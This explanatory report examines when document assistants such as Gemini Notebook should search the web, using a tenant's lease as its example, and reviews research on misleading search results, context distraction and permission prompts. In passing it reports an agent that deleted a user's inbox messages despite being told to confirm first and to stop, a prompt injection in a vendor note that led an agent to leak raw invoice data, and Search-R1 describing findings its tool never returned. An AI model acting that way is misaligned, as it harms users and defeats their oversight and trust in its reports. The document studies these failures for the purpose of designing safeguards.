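- Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly heeded the message. They declined to answer 83.7% of the questions, up from 24.4%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never declined, with or without the message. They answered from memory, and were right 39% of the time.
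- Search-R1, a small model trained specifically to search, also almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned.

In a milder version, the tool returned the usual passages with a low-confidence warning, which made little difference. The agents had no other document to use, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would return to the lease after learning that the web has nothing useful. If it answered from memory instead, it might well say 30 days.

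*LiveBrowseComp* reports a more dramatic result from a similar test. The researchers took the BrowseComp-Plus collection and removed every document that supported a correct answer, leaving irrelevant documents and ones that only resembled good evidence. Six models answered the questions both without tools and with a tool that searched the remaining documents.

The measure was pass@4, the percentage of questions that a model gets right in at least one of four attempts. It is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would score about 25. Average pass@4 was 26.1 without tools and 6.2 with search. Every model did worse with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5 to 8.0.

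According to the study, the drop occurs because agents guess an answer from memory and use search to confirm it. When they find no confirmation, they abandon the guess and follow one of the misleading documents. This fits the finding that most queries start from the model's own ideas. But pass@4 gives no credit for declining to answer, so part of the drop may come from agents that found no support and reasonably refused to guess, or that ran out of searches.

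The tenant's agent has the lease clause in its context and doesn't have to rely on memory, so the size of the drop doesn't apply here. But the agent could still follow the same sequence, reading "60 days" in the lease, looking for confirmation online, finding only pages about 30 days, and beginning to doubt its reading.

### Counting copies of one report

Agreement among web pages can look like confirmation even when the pages all copied the same source. The earlier experiments showed that repeated text influences models. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect when repeated text comes from a single weak source.

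In each of 100 scenarios, a model read five web pages about something fictional. All five pages gave the same figure and ultimately depended on one poor source. In one scenario, the source for a town's founding date was an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven of the 12 models presented the figure as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%. Those five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so they weren't simply refusing to commit themselves.

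In a stricter test, every page was equally neutral in tone, and only two citation links changed, which determined whether the pages traced back to one original source or two. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases with one source and 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. No other model distinguished the two conditions nearly as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 53 and 62 cases, and GPT-4o accepted it in all 200. Sonnet had done well in the first test because the original source sounded unreliable, not because it followed the links.

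Property websites are probably harder to judge than the pages in LaunderBench, which always showed which page cited which. Property websites rarely mark a figure as a guess and often omit its source. The models in this test read pages that the researchers supplied, but had no user document to weigh against them.

### Filling the context with web text

An agent can collect a great deal of text before it answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents through the BrowseComp-Plus questions. The typical agent made between 14 and 33 searches per question, opened one to three pages and finished with 52,000 to 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in its context, roughly ten times as many as a ten-page lease would contain. The agents found most of the useful evidence early. They tended to stop soon afterwards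 on questions they answered correctly, but on questions they failed, they kept searching for much longer and found little more.

Extra text can interfere with a passage that the model already has, because of the way models use attention. As it writes, the model gives each piece of text in its context a score and turns the scores into shares of a fixed total. The share that goes to the lease clause is

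*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*sⱼ*)),

where *s* is the score of the clause and the *sⱼ* are the scores of everything else. A paragraph about an unrelated subject gets a low score and adds almost nothing to the sum. A paragraph about notice periods gets a high one and takes attention away from the clause.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested this idea on five small models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text, and the model had to supply the code. One model's accuracy stayed above 95% up to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was random words or numbers, but fell to between 11% and 21% when sentences about other secret codes filled the same space.

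Nearly all of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In shorter prompts, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no sentence did this and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. This suggests that a page about cleaning an apartment before moving out should be harmless to the tenant, but a page that begins "The notice period is 30 days" is not.

Text can also distract a model without offering a rival answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed a passage containing the answer among many others in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They varied the share of "hard distractors", passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and filled the rest with unrelated text or a repeated sentence. Accuracy dropped steeply as hard distractors rose from 0% to 10% of the added text, and only a little more after that. For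 one model and question set, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

The attention formula helps explain why the damage comes so early. In one Llama model, a token from a hard distractor counted for about 340 times as much in the sum as a token of filler. If hard distractors make up a tenth of the added text, their part of the attention that the added text receives is

(0.1 × 340) / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.97.

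A few hard distractors lower accuracy almost as much as many do, so removing most of them helps little. Gao and colleagues found that cutting hard distractors improved accuracy about as much as cutting random passages, apparently because both made the prompt shorter. Removing the hard ones had an extra benefit only when almost none were left. An agent that discards most of the rental pages it has collected may still be distracted by the rest.

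Researchers disagree about whether length does harm by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse even when the added text was only blank space, though the loss was smaller for the commercial models it tested. Performance also fell when the study hid the added text from the model but kept the text's positions. Liu repeated this procedure and argues that it creates gaps unlike anything in the model's training. In the secret-code task, hiding the extra text lowered one model's score by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all.

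Liu did find that visible blank space hurt one model on exam questions, so length may matter more for reasoning, such as working out whether a statute voids the 60-day clause, than for looking something up, such as finding the clause.

Larger models are vulnerable as well. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting material to 11 sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The effect of this lookalike text varied widely between sets. It cut accuracy from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions about retrieved documents, but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on another.

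Lee and colleagues also compared plain models with agents that could use tools. The agents did better on clean tasks but worse on noisy ones. The researchers suggest that agents treat what their tools return as correct and carry early mistakes into later steps.

In the experiments by Liu and by Gao and colleagues, as in the tenant's case, the model always had the passage it needed. But the researchers chose the added text, and the models did not search.

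### Summarizing

When an agent's context is nearly full, many systems ask the model to summarize the work so far, delete the original text and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that a summary tends to keep the general pattern and drop exact figures, edge cases and exceptions to rules. Much of a lease consists of such details. A summary might keep "the lease requires 60 days' notice" but lose the sentence that limits the requirement to the initial term.

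Side conditions in the user's instructions, such as "Answer only from my lease," can disappear too. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), summaries kept at most 28.6% of the side conditions that users had set in a collection of real coding tasks.

How much this harms the final result is less certain. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), models compressed an agent's working context to about a tenth of its length, and the agent then succeeded on only 46.0% to 68.5% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the summary. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no meaningful change for two models with million-token context windows, whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues followed typically finished well below 160,000 tokens, so an agent with a million-token window would probably answer the tenant before it needed to summarize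 anything.

Even an accurate summary can leave out how far its contents should be trusted. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the sources in their scenarios, it recognized 97 of 100 as weak or circular. They then had it write a summary and answer from that alone, and it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100 cases. When the summary included the model's own label for the sources, it did so in only 3.

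Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that agents have a general weakness in passing on uncertainty. One step may narrowly favor one of two answers, but the next step receives only the chosen answer and treats it as settled. If the agent writes "notice period: 30 days" in its notes, the note doesn't show that the agent was unsure whether the rule applied to the lease.

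None of these studies tested summaries of user-supplied contracts, so the risk to the lease is an inference from other kinds of text.

### Writing the answer

An agent can have the right passage in its context and still not use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that in 36% to 52% of failures, depending on the agent, the agent had already retrieved a document with enough information to work out the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how often supporting evidence appeared in a model's reasoning or answer within three rounds of being retrieved. The rate was below one third for every model examined.

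Walters and colleagues looked inside three models for a possible cause. They gave each model a fact sheet naming an athlete's old club and a current Wikipedia page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, it had often still picked up the new information. In those cases, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

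The most direct evidence about supplied documents comes from *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026). It tested two open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus questions they had previously answered wrongly from memory, 25 for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. At the start of each run, the system message gave the agent excerpts that settled the question. The agent could then search the document collection for up to 20 rounds. Each model attempted each question twice, once with its earlier wrong answer in the conversation as a tentative guess and once without it.

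With search available, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. In a separate experiment with the same passages and questions but no search, it was right in 89 of 100 runs, so access to search seems to have made no difference. It searched only about half as often as it did without the decisive passage. Nemotron was right in 21 of 52 runs with search, compared with 93 of 104 without it.

Nemotron usually failed by not answering rather than by following another source. In 19 of the 51 runs that finished without a technical error, it searched until it reached the limit and then returned no text, even when the system removed the search tool and asked for a final answer. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were right, compared with 44 of 46 for Qwen3.5. A few of Nemotron's runs failed only because the program rejected answers in bold type. Accepting them would raise its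 number of correct answers from 21 to 25.

These results cover too few questions and models to support a general rate, but they show that an agent that has the answer from the start may not stop searching and give it. Neither model often replaced the supplied answer with a different one, which is somewhat reassuring. But the test didn't add a plausible competing answer to the collection, like the 30 days found on the web when the lease says 60. Unlike the tenant's question, each test question also had one correct answer, which the passage settled.

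In the same study, it mattered how a document reached the agent. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results instead of in the system message, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Supplying the passage directly raised accuracy by a further 18 points for Nemotron and 35 for Qwen3.5, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

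A model can also repeat an early mistake after it receives the right document. In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the answers to a total of 709 questions they had previously got wrong. Some conversations also included the model's old answer, stated with confidence. This hardly affected three of the models, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. If an assistant searches first and tells the tenant "30 days" before it reads the lease, some models will repeat that answer even after reading the 60-day clause.

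## When do assistants search, and what do they ask first?

Whether to search depends on what the user wants to know and on what the documents lack. The assistant often has to guess at both, though it can also ask the user. Never searching when the user has supplied documents would avoid most of the problems described earlier, but it would always give the tenant the wrong answer if the law has voided the notice clause in the lease.

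### What a search can add

The most obvious reason to search is that the documents don't contain the answer. A lease, for example, seldom includes the statute that governs it. Android Authority's *I was ready to dismiss Gemini's new Notebooks* (2026) gives an example from a notebook about garden plants. When one plant's leaves turned yellow, most of the reviewer's sources mentioned root rot. The reviewer then asked Google's Gemini app, which can search the web, and it concluded that heat stress was the more likely cause.

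The diagnosis changed because the reviewer had told Gemini about a recent heat wave, though the reviewer credits Gemini's web access. Asking the user may therefore be better than searching in some cases. The tenant's assistant could ask which state the apartment is in and whether the original term has ended before searching.

Documents also go out of date, as a lease does when the rental rules change, but some can be updated without a web search. Releasebot's *NotebookLM Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements, records that Google's document assistant began syncing files from Google Drive automatically in May 2026. If a landlord revises house rules kept in a shared Google Doc, the tenant's notebook receives the revision.

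Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* says this happens every few minutes. It also says the notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. If the landlord agreed to a shorter notice period in a comment, the assistant would not see it, and a web search wouldn't find it either.

A document can also be wrong from the start. A lease may misquote a statute or demand something unlawful, and an assistant that reads only the lease can't detect either problem unless its model can recall the relevant law from training.

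Staying within uploaded documents reduced hallucinations but also left users with the hard work of collecting references, according to Android Central's *NotebookLM just got a big upgrade* (2026). The tenant in the District of Columbia faces a greater difficulty, because someone who has never heard of the statute can't upload it. Search raised accuracy in the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Walters and colleagues, although it also introduced new errors.

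Some users complain that assistants search too little. In *Issue with Gemini's web search engine or web search*, a post on Google's developer forum, Martínez estimates that the Gemini app fails to search more than 95% of the time and asks for a switch to force it to. The estimate comes from one user, who wrote the post with Gemini's help, but the complaint shows that a rule against searching would not suit every user.

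### When the documents should be enough

When a user just wants to know what a document says, a search can only add material that the assistant has to keep out of the answer.

The user may also have chosen the documents for a reason. Since April 2026, according to Releasebot, university students aged 18 or over have been able to make their own notebooks from a teacher's materials in Google Classroom, with answers "based strictly on their class content". If the teacher's notes define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output, a web page with a more careful definition might be right about economics but of little use to a student who has to learn the one in the notes. Adding the page would also override the teacher's decision about what to leave out.

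When work is confidential, a search query can reveal what the user is working on, which is a separate concern from the quality of the answer. If an assistant reading a draft merger agreement searches for the two companies' names together with "merger approval", it tells the search engine's operator about a deal the companies may want to keep secret. The assistant could avoid this by searching for the general rule without the names, but it would first have to recognize which words are sensitive.

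Keeping an assistant off the web does not by itself keep documents inside an organization. Google's *Turn Gemini Notebook on or off for users*, a page for administrators, says human reviewers won't read organizations' uploaded files and Google won't use the files to improve its generative models. It also says an organization's data region settings, which control where Google stores its data, don't apply to data the notebook processes and caches. A company with strict rules about where its data is stored would have to consider this even if nobody searched the web.

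The tenant's question, "How much notice do I have to give?", falls between these cases because it could be about the lease or the law, and the assistant has to decide which.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the Chain of Command, the part that deals with conflicting instructions, which may come from OpenAI, the developer who built a product or the user. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level, and the model uses the levels to decide which instruction applies. If a tenant writes "Answer only from my lease" in a product whose developer has told the model to check every legal question online, those levels determine whether the model searches.

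The Chain of Command also covers incomplete instructions. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the missing details while carefully controlling its real-world side effects. An agent could reasonably take this as a reason to search the web without asking, since a search changes very little in the outside world and mainly affects the answer, through the text it adds to the context. Confidential work is an exception because the query itself is a side effect.

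OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, and models should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. That supports respecting a limit such as "only my lease". But faithfulness to intent means serving what the person wants, which can require going beyond the documents. A tenant who attaches a lease and asks how much notice to give probably wants to avoid losing money, and would want to know if the lease's notice clause is void.

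Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should think and act, relies more openly on judgment. It rules out some actions altogether, but Anthropic writes that most of the document concerns the factors and priorities it wants Claude to weigh. Claude presumably has to decide in this way whether a question about a lease also needs a web search.

Rules about instructions don't determine which source a model should believe. A web page that gives 30 days as the usual notice period contains a claim rather than an instruction, so a model could follow the Chain of Command perfectly and still accept the claim when it is wrong. A user who wants the lease to prevail on one point and the statute on another has to say so or rely on the model to work it out.

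### Four chances to ask

Instead of guessing, a system can use a permission prompt. There are at least four points at which it could ask the tenant for approval:

- **Before it searches.** The system asks whether it may use the web at all.
- **Before it sends a particular query.** It shows the tenant the words it intends to search for.
- **Before it adds a page to the user's sources.** It asks whether the housing department's page should join the lease in the tenant's collection.
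- **Before it rests a statement on the web.** It reports that the lease requires 60 days and a web page gives 30, and asks whether to use the page.

These questions serve different needs. Someone with a confidential document needs to decide before a query goes out, and would want to see its wording, because the search engine already has the query by the time the system asks about adding a page. The teacher with a curated reading list may not mind a search as long as nothing new enters the collection. The last question is the most useful for the tenant, because the system can't describe the disagreement until it has found it.

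A user who agrees at one point hasn't necessarily agreed at the others. The tenant might be glad for the agent to look up the statute but not want a property company's blog to replace the lease. A tenant who declines to save a page may not realize that the model has already read it.

Asking every time would be tiresome, since an answer that takes ten searches would mean ten interruptions. Settings can replace some of these questions. A switch that turns off web access settles the first question in advance, and a list of approved websites could settle the third. The last question is harder to settle beforehand because neither the user nor the developer knows which disagreements the search will find.

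### How NotebookLM began to search

Google's NotebookLM shows how these choices can change within one product. Google introduced it in 2023 as Project Tailwind, a tool for asking questions about a user's own documents. When Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026, more than 30 million people and 600,000 organizations were using it (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*).

At first, users had to find every source themselves. *New in NotebookLM* (Bignell, 2025) announced a "Discover sources" button in April 2025. The user described a topic, and NotebookLM gathered hundreds of web pages and recommended up to ten, each with a note on why it was relevant. The user could import them with one click. Because the user started the search and decided what to keep, there was little need for a separate permission prompt.

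*NotebookLM adds Deep Research and support for more source types* (Agrawal and Wang, 2025) introduced two kinds of search in November 2025. Fast Research scans the web quickly and returns sources for the user to review. Deep Research makes a plan, browses hundreds of websites, refines its searches as it learns, and writes a report. The user can add both the report and its sources to the notebook. The user again starts the process, but in Deep Research the agent chooses many of the later steps.

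NotebookLM's chat may have been starting searches on its own by spring 2026. *NotebookLM Change How It Answers Questions* (2026), a video from the NotebookLM course provider Thoughts Brewing, reports that the chat started Fast Research when the user's sources had no answer, often without asking. For example, a question about current versions of Linux could trigger a search in a notebook that held an old book. The user could then have ten or more unwanted results to clear away, and the presenter found no setting to turn the searches off.

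On the same day, April 26, Android Authority's review of Gemini's notebooks said that NotebookLM could not use the wider web in its responses. The two accounts may be compatible. In the video, the results waited in a panel where the user could import them or choose "Delete without importing", so NotebookLM may have searched the web and suggested pages without using them in its answers until the user imported them. It's also possible that only some users had the feature.

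The video is weak evidence that the behavior was common, and none of the announcements in Releasebot's collection between December 2025 and May 2026 mentions searches that start from chat. If the report is accurate, NotebookLM asked users before adding pages but not before searching for them.

On June 8, 2026, Google announced that chat in NotebookLM can use Google Search to find pages and add them to the notebook. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) explain in *Do better research with NotebookLM* that a user can start with a loose idea and build a collection through conversation. Google offered this first to AI Ultra subscribers and to business customers with the AI Expanded Access add-on.

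### What Gemini Notebook asks now

In the announcement, Google assures users that they are "still in control of the sources that you add". NotebookLM's account posted the same day about finding and adding sources "with your permission!" (reproduced in Nokiapoweruser, 2026). Nokiapoweruser takes this to mean that the tool needs explicit permission before it searches, but the permission could cover finding the pages, adding them or both.

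A reviewer's experience fits the narrower meaning. In Android Authority's *After the latest NotebookLM update, I'm rethinking how much I trust AI* (2026), the reviewer talks through a rough idea while relevant sources appear, then can review them and import the useful ones. The review doesn't mention the assistant asking a question before it searches.

Google's current help pages for Gemini Notebook describe the same arrangement, in which the user can complete research within the chat and then select which findings to import as sources. The pages don't mention a prompt before a search or a query, or a switch that would keep chat off the web. Administrators can turn the whole product on or off for a group, but the page that explains this doesn't mention a separate control for web search.

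This makes it hard to interpret the chat help page's sentence that responses "only use data from your sources", since the same page lists searching the web among chat's actions. An older version of the page, Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, has almost the same sentence and doesn't mention web search. Google probably wrote the sentence before chat could search the web and kept it after adding that feature.

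The sentence could still be true in a narrow sense if chat never uses a web page in an answer until the user imports it, because the page is then one of "your sources". But Google also says that people can use the newer chat features "with or without sources", and an answer in a notebook without sources has to come from somewhere else. Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* still lists missing information as a reason the tool may be unable to answer.

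Importing has another weakness as the point of control. Each Fast Research result comes with a short description of how it relates to the user's query, so the system must have processed something about the page before the user approved it. Google doesn't say whether these descriptions can also affect what the chat writes next. A tenant who declines to import a page about 30-day notice knows it won't appear in the list of sources, but can't be sure it didn't influence the conversation.

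The tenant does have some control afterwards. They could ask about the lease with only the lease selected as a source, then add the statute and ask again. This is the closest thing to choosing which statements should be based on web sources, but the tenant has to think of it themselves.

### Where Google puts the switch

Google gives users different kinds of control in its other products. The comparison below also draws on Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* and *Control Gemini sources for Workspace Studio flows*, and on a forum reply to user3099 in *When you select a model, Grounding with Google Search will be forced*. Workspace Studio is a tool for automating office tasks, and AI Studio is a site where developers try out Google's models.

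| Product or feature | How a web search starts | What people can control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Research in Gemini Notebook's sources panel | The user enters a query and chooses the web instead of Google Drive | The user selects which results to import |
| Deep Research in the same panel | The user enters a question and turns on Deep Research | The user can import the report, its sources, both or neither |
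| Gemini Notebook chat | Chat can search as one of its actions | The user selects what to import; Google describes no off switch |
| Notebooks in the Gemini app | A chat can include web searches | The user can choose which chats Gemini Notebook uses as sources |
| Workspace Studio | An automated task can use public websites | An administrator can block web search |
| AI Studio | Search is on by default when the user selects a model | The user can turn it off |

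Developers and some administrators can therefore turn off web access in advance, but someone using Gemini Notebook's chat apparently can't. A company that wants employees to question their own confidential documents without risking a web search can block the web in Workspace Studio, but the only control Google describes for Gemini Notebook would remove the product altogether.

Turning on web search may mean that the assistant will search or only that it can. In the forum post, Martínez prefers Gemini overall but uses Claude every day because, by that account, turning on an integration guarantees that Claude will use it. Anthropic's developer guide, however, says the model decides whether a question needs a web search. Turning search off is clearer, at least for new searches, but pages from an earlier search may remain in the conversation or among the saved sources.

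### When the web becomes a source

Web material can also enter a notebook without the user importing a web page. Android Authority's April review found that chats in the Gemini app's notebooks synced to NotebookLM as sources. The reviewer liked this because Gemini could search the web and the chat's results would then be available alongside the garden documents. Since October 2026, users have also been able to add a copy of any Gemini chat to a notebook by asking, as McNeal (2026) reports in *You can now manage Gemini Notebooks directly from your Gemini chats*. Gemini can decide when a request calls for the user's notebooks.

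Imported chats and Deep Research reports differ from imported web pages because a model wrote much of their text. Suppose the tenant asks Gemini about notice periods, and it replies "30 days" after reading a property website. If that chat becomes a source, Gemini Notebook can later repeat the figure with a citation, and its answer will be faithful to one of the tenant's sources. But the citation will lead to the chat, and the tenant will have to look there for the website, which the chat may not name.

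Google's help pages describe one kind of citation for all of this material and mention no mark that distinguishes uploaded files from web pages found by search or reports written by a model. The source's title may show the difference, as with "Signed lease" and "Deep Research report". When a source is very short, Gemini Notebook refers to the whole document instead of citing a passage, so a one-paragraph amendment to the lease would get a less precise citation than a long web page.

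The tenant can deselect or delete the chat. But when an answer cites the tenant's own notebook, the tenant has little reason to suspect that the figure came from a property website.

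## How much can a permission prompt protect?

A permission prompt lets the user decide whether their question needs a web search. The tenant can refuse the search if they only want to know what the lease requires, or agree to it if they want to know what the law allows the landlord to demand.

A prompt can also show users what their documents don't cover. A tenant who reads "Your lease doesn't state whether the law allows this clause. Search the web?" learns that the lease can't settle the question. If the tenant declines the search, no search results enter the model's context, so repeated pages, near matches and distracting text can't affect the answer.

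A refusal has that effect only if the software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. A tenant who types "ask me before you search" also relies on the model to comply. A system can instead withhold the search tool until the tenant clicks a button.

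The other benefits have limits too. The tenant knows what they meant to ask but may not know that a statute could void the clause, so they may see no reason to search. The assistant can also be wrong about what the lease omits. If the system retrieved the wrong passages from a long document, the assistant may ask to search the web for a notice period that is on page nine of the lease.

### After a yes or a no

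The permission prompt lets the tenant decide whether the model searches, but it doesn't control how the model weighs the lease against the pages it finds. The tendencies described earlier, such as favoring repeated text and adopting plausible but wrong results, don't depend on whether the tenant clicked "Allow".

The tenant then has to catch any mistake in the finished answer, which can be difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. They readily noticed visible failures, but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. If the lease validly requires 60 days' notice, an answer that says "You need to give 30 days' notice", with a working link to a housing website, would contain a silent defect.

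Refusing a search keeps out new web pages, but not what the model learned in training. Some Claude models answered from training data when a search tool found nothing reliable. The assistant could likewise still tell the tenant "30 days", and without a search there would be no link to show where the figure came from.

A refusal can also block a search the tenant needed, for example if the law has voided the clause.

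### A simple calculation

The share of unwanted searches that prompts stop is

*S* = *a* × *r*,

where *a* is the chance that a prompt appears before an unwanted search, and *r* is the chance that the user refuses when it does. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative. Then *S* is 0.18, so prompts stop 18% of unwanted searches. Another 10% go ahead because no prompt appears, and 72% because the user agrees.

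With these numbers, a system that always asked would still stop only 20%. Doubling the refusal rate would raise the share stopped to 36%.

The refusal rate in this formula applies only to unwanted searches. A user who approves 97% of all prompts may be careless, or nearly every request may have been fine. A user who refuses everything would block every unwanted search but also lose all the useful ones. To estimate *r*, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

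### How people answer agents' prompts

Most of the evidence comes from agents that run commands, send files or spend money. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't accept everything. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and people see fewer plans.

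Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

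The decline over a session means that *a* and *r* are not independent. If a system asks before half of unwanted searches and users refuse 17% of the time, it stops 8.5% of them. If it asks before 90% but the frequent prompts reduce refusals to 5%, it stops 4.5%. Asking more often could therefore protect less, though these figures for search are only illustrative.

People judge permission requests better when the prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor.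 The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

- With a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps added, they approved 32.5%.
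- With the same information organized around a statement of the consequence, they approved 24.2%.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The last step might be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the plainest prompt to 85.8% with the most informative one, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. People who expect half of an agent's requests to be harmful may also be more suspicious than someone asking about a lease.

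The participants in Yan's study were probably more like the tenant. The 113 people analyzed had no professional software background and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, but the rate varied greatly by action. A public post saying that the user was traveling was approved by 20.6% of them, while 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

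The table applies the earlier formula to these results, keeping the illustrative assumption that a prompt appears 90% of the time.

| Study and condition | Unwanted actions refused | Share stopped if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, helpful-looking phone call | 11.8% | 11% |
| Anthropic, dangerous command | 13.6% | 12% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 41% |
| Yan, all unrequested actions | 59.6% | 54% |
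| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 75.8% | 68% |
| Yan, public post | 79.4% | 71% |

Refusal rates vary too widely to give a typical figure. They seem to depend heavily on the action and on the information about it in the prompt.

### Standing rules and "Always Allow"

A user could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this with 35 of the participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action.

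Overall, the people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of them after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if a document assistant offers "always search", "ask me" and "never search", most people might pick "ask me" and then agree when asked. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, so feeling in control is not good evidence of protection.

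Some users grant standing permission just to stop the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 people for a study of agent permissions. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without reviewing them, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

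In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. A tenant hurrying to send a notice letter might not think hard about a search prompt.

### What earlier software warnings showed

Many users ignored or misunderstood permission prompts before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions* (Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) studied the screens that listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the screens, and only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

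Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. The review *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research in which the response to a security warning had weakened by the second showing. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings much less by the end. The decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance, and in a companion experiment, attention partly recovered overnight.

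People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman. About half saw a single security warning after the first picture. The others had to dismiss a routine message about their score after each of the first 14 pictures, and saw the warning after the fifteenth.

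When a location-permission warning looked much like the score messages, the odds of clicking through were 2.6 times as high after the fifteenth picture, an estimated increase from about 25% of people to about 46%. Warnings that looked quite different showed no such increase. Some people also saw an unrelated picture of a duck, and they reacted to it no more slowly at the end, which suggests that fatigue was not the cause. Three later experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) confirmed that habituation carries over, and that giving warnings a distinct look or a different way to respond reduces the effect.

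A search prompt that looks like every other pop-up may therefore get little attention even the first time.

### How far this carries over to web search

None of these studies gives a separate refusal rate for web searches, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower rate than they found. An ordinary search resembles the call to the airport, since it seems helpful and has no obvious downside for the user. Any harm comes later, when the model follows a web page instead of the lease. The prompt shows nothing as alarming as a command to delete files, so it alone gives no reason to expect the tenant to be more cautious than Anthropic's testers.

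On the other hand, someone with a confidential document may see a search as sharing information. Participants in Yan's study refused most requests to publish the user's travel plans or read private messages. People might react similarly to a prompt that shows them the search query if it includes a name or figure from the document.

A document assistant should also need fewer prompts than a coding agent, because a simple question may take only one to three searches. Users therefore have less time to become habituated to the prompts within a session, although they may carry over habits from other software.

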